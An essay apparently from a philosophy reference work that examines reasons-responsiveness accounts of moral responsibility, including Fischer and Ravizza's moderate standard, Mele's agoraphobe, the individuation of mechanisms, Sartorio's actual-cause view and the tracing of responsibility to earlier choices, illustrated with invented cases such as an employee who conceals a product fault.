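The strong standard is too demanding. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper that tests the theory against research on autism, illustrates this with a weak-willed shoplifter. His desire for an item isn't overwhelming, but he takes it knowing that he shouldn't. Because he recognises a sufficient reason and doesn't act on it, his mechanism isn't strongly responsive, yet he is clearly responsible for the theft. Anyone else who acts against a sufficient reason also fails the standard, because the situation she is actually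 in belongs to *S*. If wrongdoers always have sufficient reason not to do wrong, then under the strong standard nobody could be blamed for wrongdoing, though people could still be praised for acting well.

In his 1987 paper *Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, Fischer treated weak responsiveness as enough. But suppose a shoplifter would have resisted his urge in only one possible situation, in which a teenager at the café next door was reading Charles Bukowski's novel *Ham on Rye*. He would have taken this as a reason not to steal. He meets the weak standard, but that hardly shows he controls his stealing. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

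*Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book, proposes the moderate standard. This standard rules out strange patterns by setting a stricter requirement for receptivity than for reactivity. Todd and Tognazzini illustrate the extra requirement with a woman who buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. Unless she has an explanation that makes sense of this, she doesn't understand how reasons of this kind compare, and she isn't responsible for buying the ticket.

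Fischer and Ravizza test whether a pattern makes sense by imagining an interviewer who asks the person about actual and hypothetical situations. The pattern may be eccentric, because the interviewer allows for the person's preferences, values and beliefs. But it must be minimally grounded in reality, so a perfectly consistent delusion wouldn't be enough.

Fischer and Ravizza require only one instance of reactivity because they think that "reactivity is all of a piece". They hold that if a mechanism can react to any sufficient reason to do otherwise, it can react to every such reason, including the one the agent actually had. On this view, a single instance is enough to show that the mechanism has the "executive power" to turn a recognised reason into action. They require a wider pattern of receptivity because someone may be able to recognise one reason but not another. Only such a pattern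 makes it plausible that the agent had the "cognitive power" to recognise the reason she actually had.

### An employee who conceals faults

Ruth signs safety statements for a firm that makes gas heaters. She is deeply loyal to the firm and has a fixed disposition to conceal its faults. A valve on a new model leaks and will probably injure ten people a year. Ruth sees this as a reason to report the fault, but she signs a statement saying that the heater has no known faults. Given her loyalty and the circumstances, she could not have done anything else.

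The number of injuries varies across the ten situations in the table, while the mechanism, her ordinary deliberation, stays the same. She is assumed to have sufficient reason to report the fault in all ten. Colin has the same job and signs the same statement. All the numbers and answers are invented.

| Situation | Injuries expected each year | Ruth sees the reason | Ruth reports the fault | Colin sees the reason | Colin reports the fault |
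|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | 5 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 (actual) | 10 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5 | 20 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 6 | 50 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 100 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 8 | 200 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 9 | 500 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 10 | 1,000 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Neither is strongly responsive, since each conceals the fault in nine of the ten situations. Both are weakly responsive, Ruth because of situation 10 and Colin because of situation 6.

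Only Ruth is moderately responsive. She thinks of one or two injuries as a normal part of making heaters and treats anything above that as a reason to speak. Her view may be bad, but an interviewer could follow it. Colin sees fifty injuries as a reason to speak but not a hundred, and he can't explain why. So if Ruth's deliberation is her own, she had guidance control when she signed. Fischer and Ravizza would then hold her responsible, although the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) would excuse her.

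It matters that Ruth signs something and doesn't merely keep quiet. If nobody would have read her report, we might hesitate to blame her for failing to protect the customers, just as we hesitate to blame Bob for failing to call the police when the phones were dead. But she would still have signed a false statement.

The theory accounts well for the witness, too. If her brother had been at home on the night of the crime, she would have had sufficient reason to give the court a different answer, and her honesty would have led her to give it. On this reading, the disposition that rules out lying also makes her responsive to reasons, so she can have guidance control of her answer without being able to lie.

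However, this depends on how we describe what she did. If the act is "telling the truth", doing otherwise means lying, so Fischer and Ravizza's account requires a possible situation in which she has sufficient reason to lie and does. A witness who would lie to keep a murderer from finding a child meets this requirement. One who would tell the truth even then does not, so on their account she wouldn't be responsible for telling the truth, at least under that description. Wolf would object that someone who tells the truth for good reasons deserves praise, whatever she would tell the murderer.

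### Mele's agoraphobe

The thief recognises every reason not to steal the scarf, so he is receptive to reasons. If anything excuses him, it is that he couldn't react to them. But perhaps he would have run out without the scarf if the shop had caught fire. If one such situation is enough to make him reactive to reasons, he may be responsible under the theory.

Alfred Mele raised this problem with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years despite everything his family has said and offered. Fred misses his daughter's wedding. But he fears raging fires more than going out, and if his house had been on fire that day, he would have gone to the wedding. Fred therefore seems to have the single instance of reactivity that Fischer and Ravizza require. Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for staying at home, since he isn't responsible for his phobia and only something as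 frightening as a fire would have got him out.

Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, answer that Fred is responsible but that they wouldn't blame him. People can be responsible for acts that deserve neither praise nor blame, and even when someone is a fit target for resentment, it may be wrong, all things considered, to resent him. They hold that a man isn't responsible if his urges are literally irresistible or if someone else controls him like a marionette, but Fred's fear, though very strong, is not irresistible.

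There probably is a difference between Fred and the marionette. But if Fred can be responsible for missing the wedding without being to blame for it, then showing that the thief and the callous man are responsible doesn't show that we should blame them. For that we would need a further theory of blameworthiness. Fischer and Ravizza accept this and suggest that blameworthiness could depend partly on how drastic an incentive the person would have needed to act differently.

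The claim that reactivity is all of a piece is also hard to believe about Fred. A man who can lift a twenty-kilogram sack may be unable to lift a hundred-kilogram one, and it isn't obvious why the power to act on reasons should be different. The fire is a poor test of that power because, besides giving Fred a weightier reason to leave, it gives him a second fear that is greater than the first. A better test would be a weighty reason that doesn't frighten him, such as the chance to save a stranger's life by walking to the end of the road. If he would leave the house for that reason, it would be more plausible that he could have gone to the wedding.

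Fischer later became more willing to change the theory. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006), he says he could accept Mele's suggestion of a stronger reactivity condition, on which Fred isn't responsive enough to be responsible. He pictures "spheres of responsiveness" in which reactions to the most extreme incentives lie in the outer spheres and may not count, though he notes that the borders would be hard to draw. He thinks the change is compatible with the view that reactivity is all of a piece, since a person who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult to do so in a particular context. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) also amends the condition in response to Mele, by distinguishing weakly from strongly sufficient reasons.

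Fischer is right that the main parts of his theory would survive this. On his theory, responsibility could still be compatible with determinism and not require regulative control. But he would lose the easy argument for requiring only weak reactivity. If reacting to a fire doesn't show enough control over missing a wedding, one possible reaction isn't sufficient, and we need a way to specify which reactions are.

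### Reasons that a person can't recognise

Todd and Tognazzini's objection concerns receptivity. In their example, Tony slaps a neighbour across the face to amuse a friend. The slap will hurt, which is a sufficient reason not to do it, but Tony can't recognise this neighbour's pain as a reason. He can recognise anyone else's, and in some possible situation he refrains from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her. His mechanism therefore appears to be moderately responsive, although he could not have recognised the reason not to slap this neighbour. Todd and Tognazzini think it would be unfair to blame him.

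Fischer and Ravizza could reply that a blind spot for a single person makes no sense, so Tony's receptivity doesn't form an understandable pattern. But this reply would excuse too much. Tony would also escape responsibility for slapping Jessica when he knows that her pain is a reason not to, because he acts from the same mechanism.

Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs. One is to treat receptivity like reactivity and claim that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise them all. They find this implausible, since people surely can have blind spots, and many critics already reject the corresponding claim about reactivity.

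A more modest proposal is that an agent who is receptive to one reason of a given type is receptive to all reasons of that type. If a man sees that he shouldn't have broken a promise to Jim but says he can't see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we would suspect him of being obstinate or lying. Todd and Tognazzini find this proposal appealing, but it doesn't solve the problem. Tony might be able to recognise every type of reason except pain, and pain might be the only reason not to slap the neighbour.

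They therefore recommend adding the condition that there must be at least one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the agent recognises it. Tony doesn't meet this condition, so he isn't responsible.

The new condition excludes Tony, but it is as lax as weak responsiveness was. Suppose Tony would have recognised his neighbour's pain as a reason if a brass band had been passing, but not otherwise. He now meets the condition, though he seems no more responsible than before. The obvious remedy is to require an understandable pattern here as well, so that he must be able to recognise this reason across a reasonable range of circumstances.

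In situations 1 and 2, Ruth doesn't see the injuries as a reason to report the fault. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, she would still be responsible for concealing it, because her deliberation is receptive enough overall. For Todd and Tognazzini, her responsibility would depend on whether she could have seen the reason. If she had never thought about what one injury means to the person injured, she probably could have. If nothing could have made one injury matter to her, they would excuse her.

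Whether the callous man is responsible depends on the same question. If he understands that another person's need is a reason to help and just doesn't care, his receptivity is intact, and he can be responsible as long as he would act on some sufficient reason. If he can't see need as a reason at all, Fischer and Ravizza may still hold him responsible because he recognises other moral reasons, such as promises. Todd and Tognazzini would side with Wolf, who excuses JoJo because JoJo can't see what is wrong with his cruelty.

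Some philosophers will say that Tony is to blame because responsibility depends on the ill will or indifference that an act expresses. Todd and Tognazzini try to avoid this objection by stipulating that Tony only wants to amuse his friend and isn't acting on a reprehensible reason. That doesn't quite work, since hitting someone for a laugh is a fairly clear way of showing contempt for him. Still, the case shows that a person can have a generally responsive mechanism and be blind to the relevant reason. Whether this excuses Tony depends on what one thinks the purpose of blame is.

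The paper on autism raises another difficulty with recognising reasons that nobody has pointed out. Peterson and Bowler asked participants what would have happened if a certain event had not occurred, and tested whether they could tell that a character in a story had a false belief. Of the autistic participants who answered the first question correctly, only 44% passed the false-belief test, compared with 76% of a control group. When Grant, Riggs and Boucher later stated the character's false belief outright, autistic children did better. The paper concludes that autistic people have trouble thinking of unstated possibilities but not reasoning about stated ones, and argues that some may therefore satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's conditions without being responsible for what they do.

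The experiments used a story about where a character will look for a ball, which has little to do with wrongdoing, and the same paper reports that autistic people distinguish moral rules from mere conventions at least as well as others do. So the experiments give little reason to excuse anyone, but they do suggest a weakness in the imaginary interview. A man in Ruth's job might tell an interviewer that ten injuries are a good reason to report a fault, even though he never thought of the customers when he signed. Fischer and Ravizza's definition requires him to recognise the reason in the situation itself, and answering well in an interview is only evidence that he would.

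### Steadman's stronger standard

If Fred meets the condition of weak reactivity, a natural response is to require a stronger one. Steadman (2012), in *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms*, agrees with Fischer and Ravizza that responsibility depends on how the actual process responds to reasons, but argues that it requires much more control than their account does. Steadman calls the required level "regular reasons-responsiveness" and combines it with a common-sense account of motivational mechanisms, aiming to answer some of the counterexamples in the literature.

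Requiring an understandable pattern in what a person does, as well as in what she recognises, would strengthen the standard but wouldn't exclude Fred. He stays indoors unless the house is on fire, and anyone who knows about his phobia can understand that pattern. Ruth's pattern is just as easy to understand, since she conceals every fault until the harm becomes enormous.

Suppose instead that responsibility requires a person to act on sufficient reasons in most of the situations in which she has them. Fred then fails the requirement, as Mele wanted, but so does Ruth, who reports the fault in only one situation out of ten. If she were a little less loyal and reported it in six, she would meet the requirement and count as responsible for concealing it in the other four. On this requirement, she would escape blame by being more committed to concealment, which can't be right.

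So we can't excuse Fred and also blame Ruth simply by counting their reactions. The difference seems to be what stops each of them. Fred wants to be at the wedding but can't bring himself to go, while Ruth has no wish to report the fault. A defender of a stronger standard could account for this by asking what each would do if they cared more about the reason they have. Ruth would have reported the fault if she had cared more about the customers than about the firm, but Fred might love his daughter even more and still not leave the house.

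This would make the standard resemble the simple conditional analysis of ability and give it a similar problem. The man who is terrified of red candy would eat it if he tried to, but he can't try. Likewise, Ruth would report the fault if she cared enough about the customers, but her loyalty may leave her unable to care that much. Fischer and Ravizza can say that her inability to care doesn't matter, because they never required that she could have done otherwise. They would then have to explain why Fred's inability to overcome his fear does matter, when neither he nor Ruth can change what stops them by trying.

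## What counts as the mechanism that produces an act

Fred can't overcome his fear of going out, and Ruth can't care more about the customers than about the firm. Whether either of them is responsive to reasons depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine other situations. If we hold fixed only that they are deliberating, they will respond to more reasons than if we also hold fixed Fred's fear and Ruth's loyalty.

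Fischer and Ravizza test whether the mechanism, rather than the agent, responds to reasons because of Frankfurt cases. In these cases, Jones's deliberation would respond to a contrary reason, but Black would stop Jones from acting on it. Jones's deliberation is easy to tell apart from Black's manipulation. A fixed disposition is harder to separate from the agent's deliberation because it works through that deliberation.

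### One employee under two descriptions

Ruth would report the leaking valve only if she expected it to injure a thousand people a year. Suppose the mechanism that produces her signature is "deliberation". She deliberates whether she expects ten injuries or a thousand, so the same mechanism operates in both situations, and she reports the fault when she expects a thousand. Since she also recognises reasons in an understandable pattern, the mechanism is moderately responsive.

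If the mechanism is instead "deliberation in which loyalty to the firm is decisive", it isn't operating when she expects a thousand injuries, because loyalty isn't decisive then. Only the other nine situations count, and she conceals the fault in all of them. Under this description she fails even the weak standard and isn't responsible, although nothing about her has changed.

The description looks like a trick because it includes the outcome of her deliberation. A bank robber could escape blame in the same way by attributing the robbery to "deliberation that ends in robbing a bank", which by definition always ends in a robbery. Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book rules out mechanisms whose operation includes the act. A description can also be too broad. If "activity in the brain" were one mechanism, it would include both Jones's own reasoning and whatever Black would have done to his brain,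 and we couldn't use the theory to distinguish them.

If we set these extremes aside, Ruth's case is fairly clear. A sensible description might mention her loyalty, which helps explain why she signed, but it wouldn't specify that her loyalty outweighs her other reasons. When she expects a thousand injuries, she is just as loyal but still reports the fault.

The choice of description matters more for a colleague, Irene, who is so loyal that no reason would make her report a fault. If the mechanism is deliberation governed by that loyalty, it never responds to reasons to report, and Irene isn't responsible. If the mechanism is simply deliberation, we can consider situations where she deliberates but cares less about the firm, and in some of those she reports the fault.

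Both answers are awkward. If we hold Irene's loyalty fixed, she is excused because she is even more committed to concealment than Ruth. If we may imagine her loyalty weaker, it seems we may also imagine the thief's urge weaker, and with a weak enough urge he would have left the scarf. Anyone who wants to blame Irene and excuse the thief has to explain why we may vary her loyalty but not his urge. Knowles had much the same difficulty when he counted the thief's urge, but not the callous man's indifference, among the circumstances of the act.

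### Fischer and Ravizza's answer

Michael Bratman asked Fischer and Ravizza how they individuate mechanisms, that is, how they decide whether two processes are of the same kind. His question concerned Judith, who has always been peaceful. Scientists secretly give her a strong but not irresistible desire to be violent, and she attacks a friend. Fischer and Ravizza say that she isn't responsible, because the mechanism isn't her own. But if the mechanism is just the way the desire works in her now, a desire that she had developed naturally might work in the same way. If it is the process by which the scientists implanted the desire, that process ended before the attack.

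Fischer and Ravizza say they have no worked-out theory of how to tell one mechanism from another. They rely on distinctions that seem natural, try to apply them consistently, and ask readers to check whether they have succeeded. They think it "tolerably clear" that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning in which someone has implanted crucial inputs or is processing them electronically. An agent needn't know everything about where the inputs came from or how the mechanism works.

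By this standard, Ruth and Irene are both reasoning in the ordinary way, since nobody implanted their loyalty. That supports describing the mechanism broadly, as "deliberation", at least for Ruth. The standard is also a reasonable starting point, because people can tell reasoning from a reflex without a theory of either.

However, it is less helpful in the difficult cases. Someone who wants to excuse Fred could plausibly say that terror of a fire is a different mechanism from the reasoning that kept him away from the wedding, so his running out of a burning house shows nothing about that reasoning. But one could also say that the prospect of a thousand injuries would horrify Ruth and start a different mechanism in her, which would excuse her too. If we accept this argument only for Fred, the reason may be that we already want to excuse him and blame her. Our verdicts about responsibility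 would then determine what we count as a mechanism, when the theory is supposed to base those verdicts on mechanisms.

Brain science doesn't provide an independent way to identify the mechanism. Vincent suggests that the processes Fischer and Ravizza have in mind presumably run on some kind of hardware, such as the brain. But the same brain activity would realise both Ruth's "deliberation" and her "deliberation governed by loyalty", so we couldn't work out from even a complete record of it which other situations to compare with the actual one.

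### McKenna's responsive agents

Michael McKenna proposed in 2013 that agents, not mechanisms, respond to reasons. This fits ordinary speech, in which we say that Ruth notices that a valve is dangerous and decides what to do about it. It also avoids the question of how to divide her thinking into mechanisms.

McKenna accepts Frankfurt's conclusion that Jones is responsible without alternatives, so he has to explain how Jones himself can be responsive to reasons despite Black. Roughly, he treats Black as part of Jones's surroundings and judges Jones's responsiveness by what Jones would do if he had various reasons and nobody was waiting to interfere. Jones has the same capacities whether or not Black is there, and he used them in making his decision. Unlike the new dispositionalists, McKenna doesn't conclude that Jones could have done otherwise.

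If McKenna's standard for agents is about as demanding as Fischer and Ravizza's for mechanisms, Ruth is responsible. She herself recognises most of the reasons to report the fault, and she would act on one of them. Her loyalty is part of her, unlike Black's interference, so we cannot set it aside. Irene's loyalty is also part of her. With it in place, no reason would make her report the fault, so an agent-based test seems to excuse her.

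The thief is a problem for this approach because he responds to reasons well enough when he chooses a job or crosses a road. McKenna must therefore ask whether the thief was responsive to reasons when it came to this theft, given how he came to commit it. But how he came to commit it is more or less what Fischer means by the mechanism. McKenna's proposal avoids arbitrary descriptions of Ruth's thinking, but he must still decide which features of the thief's situation to hold fixed.

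*Mechanisms that respond to reasons* (2012), an Aristotelian account, treats agents themselves as the mechanisms. This is a sensible way to think about agency in general, but if the mechanism is Jones, it can't be used to distinguish his own reasoning from Black's manipulation.

### Sartorio's actual causes

Carolina Sartorio agrees with Frankfurt that freedom depends on what actually brings an act about. She counts a person as sensitive to reasons when the person's act has the right actual causes, rather than defining sensitivity by what a mechanism or an agent would do in other situations. Those causes may include the person's reasons for acting, and they must include the absence of sufficient reasons not to act, across a wide enough range of such reasons.

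Sartorio (2018), in *Replies to Critics*, gives the example of Ann, a careful driver. Ann keeps going partly because the road continues ahead, and partly because there is no fire engine nearby with its siren on. If one appeared, she would slow down or stop, but Sartorio also thinks that the absence of a fire engine is already affecting how Ann drives.

Another of Sartorio's examples compares two killers. Frank shoots his enemy Furt out of revenge, but would have held back if he had learned that Furt had five dependent children. Insensitive Frank shoots his own enemy for similar reasons, and would have done so however many children the man had. On her account, the absence of dependent children is one of the causes of Frank's act but not of Insensitive Frank's, and this kind of difference makes Frank sensitive to reasons.

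In *Causation and Free Will*, Sartorio relies on four claims about causation. Absences can be causes. Whether one thing causes another can depend on facts outside the process that connects them. Causation isn't always transitive, so a cause of a cause of an act need not be a cause of the act. And a cause makes a difference, but only in the weak sense that its absence wouldn't have caused the same effect.

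The last two claims allow Sartorio to deal with Frankfurt cases. Suppose a neuroscientist would have made Frank shoot Furt if Frank had not wanted revenge. Frank would have shot Furt with or without the desire for revenge, yet she still counts the desire as a cause. Its absence would have prompted the neuroscientist to act, and the neuroscientist would have caused the shooting. But causation isn't always transitive, so it doesn't follow that the absence would have caused the shooting.

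Sartorio's account doesn't require us to say what mechanism led Ruth to sign, but it does raise the question of which reasons count towards her sensitivity. Ruth would have reported the fault if she had expected it to injure a thousand people, so the absence of that danger can count as a cause of her signing. The absence of a fault that would injure five hundred can't, because she would have signed even if there had been one. If only injuries to customers matter, one absence is a narrow range, and Ruth may not be sensitive enough to be responsible. If other reasons matter too, the range could be much wider, since she would presumably have reported the fault if her managers had told her to, or if concealing it would have bankrupted the firm. She might then be responsible for signing partly because she is sensitive to what is good for her employer, which seems an odd basis for blaming her for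 what happens to the customers.

Critics of Sartorio's book raise a related problem about two people who are insensitive to exactly the same reasons, one because of an addiction and the other because of a peculiar character. If the same absences cause what the two people do, Sartorio must treat them alike. Fischer and Ravizza can say that different kinds of mechanism produce the two acts. They then need a way to individuate the mechanisms, but Sartorio's account seems to leave out the difference altogether.

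### The challenge of irrelevance

Sartorio also argues against Fischer and Ravizza. She asks why, if what Black would have done is irrelevant to Jones's responsibility, it matters how Jones's deliberation would have gone in situations that never arise.

*Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* calls this the challenge of irrelevance and restates it as a conflict between three claims:

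1. A person is morally responsible for an act only if she is responsive to reasons in performing it.
2. If her responsiveness consists in what she would do given other reasons, it plays no part in the causal explanation of what she actually does.
3. If a fact plays no part in the causal explanation of her act, it is irrelevant to whether she is responsible for it.

Together the second and third claims make responsiveness irrelevant to responsibility, which contradicts the first. The third explains why Black doesn't matter, so followers of Frankfurt can't easily drop it. The second has some intuitive support. If a fragile glass falls and doesn't break, its fragility doesn't seem to explain why. Similarly, the fact that Ruth would have reported a much more dangerous fault doesn't seem to explain why she concealed this one.

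The challenge may also affect people who reject Frankfurt cases. Gunnar Björnsson and Karl Persson think that when we hold someone responsible, we judge that her motives are an important part of the explanation for what she did. This would account for excuses such as "I was forced", which offer a different explanation of the act. If what matters is that her motives explain the act, a capacity that explains nothing about it again seems irrelevant.

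Sartorio isn't satisfied with Fischer's answer that other possible situations only help to describe the actual process. In her theory, facts about what would have happened matter only if they help to determine what actually causes or explains the act. Fischer and Ravizza count such facts even when they don't help to determine this.

### A reply from Lewis's model of explanation

According to David Lewis, to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, so an explanation can mention something that caused nothing itself. For example, it is informative to say that the orchids died because Flora failed to water them, even if an absence of watering can't literally cause anything.

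*Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* uses Lewis's model to deny the second claim, that responsiveness plays no part in explaining the act. This reply needs to show that responsiveness carries information about the states of mind that actually led to the act. Flora's failure to water the orchids gives us information about what would have happened if she had watered them, and responsiveness gives us similar information about an agent. But Black's presence also gives us information about what would have happened, so if that were enough, Black would be part of the explanation too.

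It does so by assuming that being responsive to reasons consists partly in having beliefs and desires that are sensitive to reasons and evidence, and that this sensitivity is part of what makes a belief or desire normal. Frank and Insensitive Frank may each believe that his enemy should die, but only Frank would revise his belief if he learned about the children. Philosophers who identify beliefs partly by their possible effects on other beliefs and on behaviour will say that these are different mental states. So if we learn that Frank was responsive to reasons, we learn something about what caused him to shoot, but if we learn that Black was waiting, we learn nothing about what caused Jones to act.

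The idea that a mechanism produces an act depends on the causal theory of action, the theory that beliefs and desires cause what people do. Hu's *Reasons-Responsiveness, Action and Control* (2020) combines that theory with the view that free agency is the ability to respond to reasons.

The reply meets the challenge as stated, but the idea of a normal mental state is hard to apply to fixed dispositions. The article compares stubborn beliefs with the Capgras delusion, in which a patient can't stop believing that an impostor has replaced a friend, and suggests that Insensitive Frank would probably escape responsibility because his state of mind is abnormal. But neither a man who won't reconsider his revenge nor an employee who puts her firm first need be ill. Ruth's loyalty gives way when she expects a thousand injuries, so it is at least somewhat sensitive to reasons, and on this view she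 can be responsible. Irene's loyalty never gives way. If that makes her state of mind abnormal, her unreasonableness excuses her; if it doesn't, something other than sensitivity to reasons must decide what counts as normal.

### Clarke and Sartorio on absent reasons

Randolph Clarke doubts that actual causes can capture all the sensitivity to reasons that matters. Suppose a man backs his car out without looking and hits a bicycle. He wouldn't have noticed a dog or a pram either, so their absence didn't cause him to drive as he did. But he was able to notice such things, and Clarke thinks this unused capacity is an important part of the man's freedom.

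Clarke also questions whether Sartorio can use absent reasons in Frankfurt cases. Suppose Frank would normally have spared Furt for the sake of his children, had there been any, but a neuroscientist would have kept Frank from noticing them and made sure that he fired. Frank would then have shot Furt even if there had been children. This makes it doubtful that the absence of children is a cause of the shooting, and if it isn't, Frank's act has different causes from an ordinary shooting. Sartorio's test for difference-making doesn't settle this, because every cause must pass it but something could pass it without being a cause.

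In *Absence of action*, Clarke (2012) argues that an absence is nothing at all, although it can still be true that someone omitted to do something and that this had results. He is open to some theories of causation by absences, and in *Absence Causation for Causal Dispositionalists* (2018) he modifies a theory that explains causation in terms of dispositions so that it can include causation by absences.

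Sartorio says her theory doesn't require absences to be causes in the strict sense. She suggests that Phil Dowe's notion of quasi-causation could replace causation where necessary. On Dowe's account, the lack of a sprinkler quasi-causes a fire if something else, such as an electrical fault, causes it and a sprinkler would have prevented it. This works well for the fire, but it doesn't obviously solve Clarke's problem about Frank. Furt's having children wouldn't have prevented the shooting, because the neuroscientist would then have forced Frank to shoot. Sartorio could say that a forced shooting would have been a different act from the one Frank performed, but then her account would depend on a disputed view about how to individuate acts.

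Clarke's deepest objection is that absent reasons may affect what people do only because people have the powers to recognise reasons and act on them. Those powers would then be more basic than the actual causes. In *Replies to critics*, Sartorio (2018) responds to Clarke on absences and on facts about what is possible. She allows that facts about what would have happened can matter to freedom if they help to make the causal facts what they are.

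She makes the same concession to Whittle and Carlos Moya, who had also argued that abilities or capacities come first. Suppose John can swim and could easily save a drowning child, but he doesn't try. His ability to save the child may be part of what makes his failure to try a cause of the death, and that causal fact may make him responsible. Or a single fact, that he would have saved the child if he had tried, may separately explain his ability and what his failure caused. Sartorio accepts that either could be true. Her theory requires only that freedom depend entirely on the actual causes and whatever makes them causes.

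This answers the charge that Sartorio has to deny the importance of abilities, but it brings her much closer to Fischer and Ravizza. They can say that the responsiveness of Ruth's deliberation is also an actual fact, which depends on what Ruth would do in other situations. Clarke and Sartorio still disagree about abilities that have no effect on the act. If Ruth could have reported a fault that would injure five hundred people, although she wouldn't have, Clarke would count that unused ability in deciding how free she was when she signed. Sartorio would count it only if it helped to explain why Ruth signed.

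## How the disposition was acquired: earlier choices, upbringing and manipulation

Clarke and Sartorio disagree about which facts matter when Ruth signs the safety statement. A customer injured by the heater might also want to know how she became so loyal. Perhaps she kept quiet about small faults in her first years at the firm, when she could easily have spoken up, and each silence made the next one easier. Perhaps her parents founded the firm and taught her from infancy that nothing mattered more. Or perhaps her managers recently had a surgeon secretly alter her brain. She could deliberate in the same way in all three cases, yet most people would blame her if her own earlier choices had made her so loyal and excuse her if the surgeon had.

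### Tracing an act to an earlier choice

Tom becomes violent when he drinks. One evening he willingly drinks so much that he can't restrain his anger, and he punches someone. By then he has no alternative, but that hardly excuses him, because he could have stayed sober. Philosophers who blame him for the punch because he chose to drink are tracing his responsibility to an earlier act. *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (2018) quotes Manuel Vargas's definition of tracing as the idea that responsibility for an outcome may rest on the agent at some suitable earlier time rather than at the moment just before the outcome.

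The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, from which Tom comes, revises the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) to allow for him. Under the revised principle, a person is morally responsible for what she does at a given time only if one of these conditions holds:

- she could have done otherwise at that time;
- she couldn't, but the psychological character from which she acted is partly the product of something she did earlier, when she could have done otherwise.

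Defenders of PAP have traced responsibility in this way since Aristotle, and it is their usual answer to the case of Luther. It would also work for the witness. Suppose that at nine she admitted breaking a neighbour's window when she could have blamed the dog, and that such choices helped make her someone who can't lie to a court. She then meets the revised condition, so a defender of PAP can give her credit for her answer.

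Like van Inwagen's weaker condition, though, this one may not distinguish the witness from the thief. If the thief's compulsion grew partly out of stealing sweets for fun at twelve, he meets the condition too. A defender of tracing will have to say more about which earlier choices count and how much they must have contributed to the disposition.

*In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer, 2016) answers two philosophers, Matt King and Andrew Khoury, who think that a theory of responsibility can do without tracing. King argues that recklessness or negligence fully explains the responsibility of people like Tom, who was reckless when he ordered the drinks. On this view, there is nothing further to explain about the punch. That is fairly persuasive about Tom, but it has no obvious counterpart for praise. The witness's admirers credit her for what she said in court, and they would find it strange to credit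 her only for telling the truth about a window when she was nine.

### Whether people can foresee what they will become

We can trace a drunk driver's responsibility to his earlier drinking partly because people know what alcohol does. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow. He had control over whether to get drunk, and he knew, or should have known, that it might lead to such an accident. If the host had told him that the punch contained no alcohol, we couldn't trace his responsibility for the accident to his drinking in the same way.

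People forming their characters usually know little about what will result. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many cases that seem well suited to tracing, which bases responsibility for an act on an earlier choice, do not meet its knowledge requirement. His best-known example is Jeff, a middle manager who has to tell a group of long-serving employees that they have lost their jobs. He does it rudely and without considering their feelings, because he is a jerk. He made himself one at fifteen because jerks seemed to do well with girls, and he had no idea then that he would one day dismiss anybody.

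Jeff's case is a problem for tracing if three things are true of it:

1. Jeff is responsible for the way he dismisses the employees.
2. When he dismisses them, he lacks the control that responsibility requires.
3. At no suitable earlier time could he reasonably have foreseen that he would dismiss them in this way.

If so, we must abandon or refine tracing, relax the knowledge requirement, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

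Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff lacks control, since people act from habit all the time without losing control, and we normally assume that even a thorough jerk could rise above his jerkiness. Their main reply is that Jeff, at fifteen, could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly if he became a jerk. They think this is enough foresight, even though he couldn't have foreseen that he would dismiss these employees on this day, or that he would dismiss anyone. Similarly, people who choose to get drunk don't know in detail what they will do later. Vargas had anticipated this reply and suggested that Jeff might have thought of himself as becoming "cool". Fischer and Tognazzini answer that becoming cool in this way would still lead him to treat people badly, and that he should have expected it might.

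This seems right about Jeff, but Jeff planned to change his character, and most people change without planning to. Suppose that Ruth first let a colleague's typing error pass, then a late inspection, then a customer's complaint. She never decided to become someone who conceals dangerous faults. She could perhaps have foreseen that she was getting into the habit of covering for the firm. Whether that is close enough to concealing a leaking valve depends on how broadly we may describe the outcome she had to foresee, and Fischer and Tognazzini give no rule for this. Almost anyone can foresee that what she does today might make her a worse person in some way, so if that description were enough, the knowledge requirement would exclude hardly anybody.

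Vargas also describes Paulina, whose fear of large reptiles paralyses her while an alligator takes her small son. She could have had therapy years earlier, but she had no reason then to think that the fear would ever endanger a child. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that if she really was paralysed, she isn't responsible, and if she wasn't, she had control and there is nothing to trace. (If we insist on blaming her, they suggest tracing the blame to her failure to find out about Florida's wildlife before she took him there.)

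The reply suits Paulina, whose fear stops her from doing what she desperately wants to do, but it doesn't apply to every fixed disposition. If the callous man's indifference determined what he did as firmly as Paulina's fear did, many people would still blame him. In his case, the dispute is over whether to infer that he is blameless from his lack of control, or that he had control from the fact that he is to blame.

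### Self-forming actions and the regress

The libertarian Robert Kane thinks we trace responsibility backwards because we want to know whether a person made himself what he is. In *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood*, Kane (2009) imagines a young man on trial for beating someone to death in a robbery. At first the people in court feel only anger at him. As they hear about the parents who neglected him and the adults who abused him, some of the anger shifts to those people, but not all of it. They wonder whether his upbringing entirely determined what he became or whether he is partly responsible for it.

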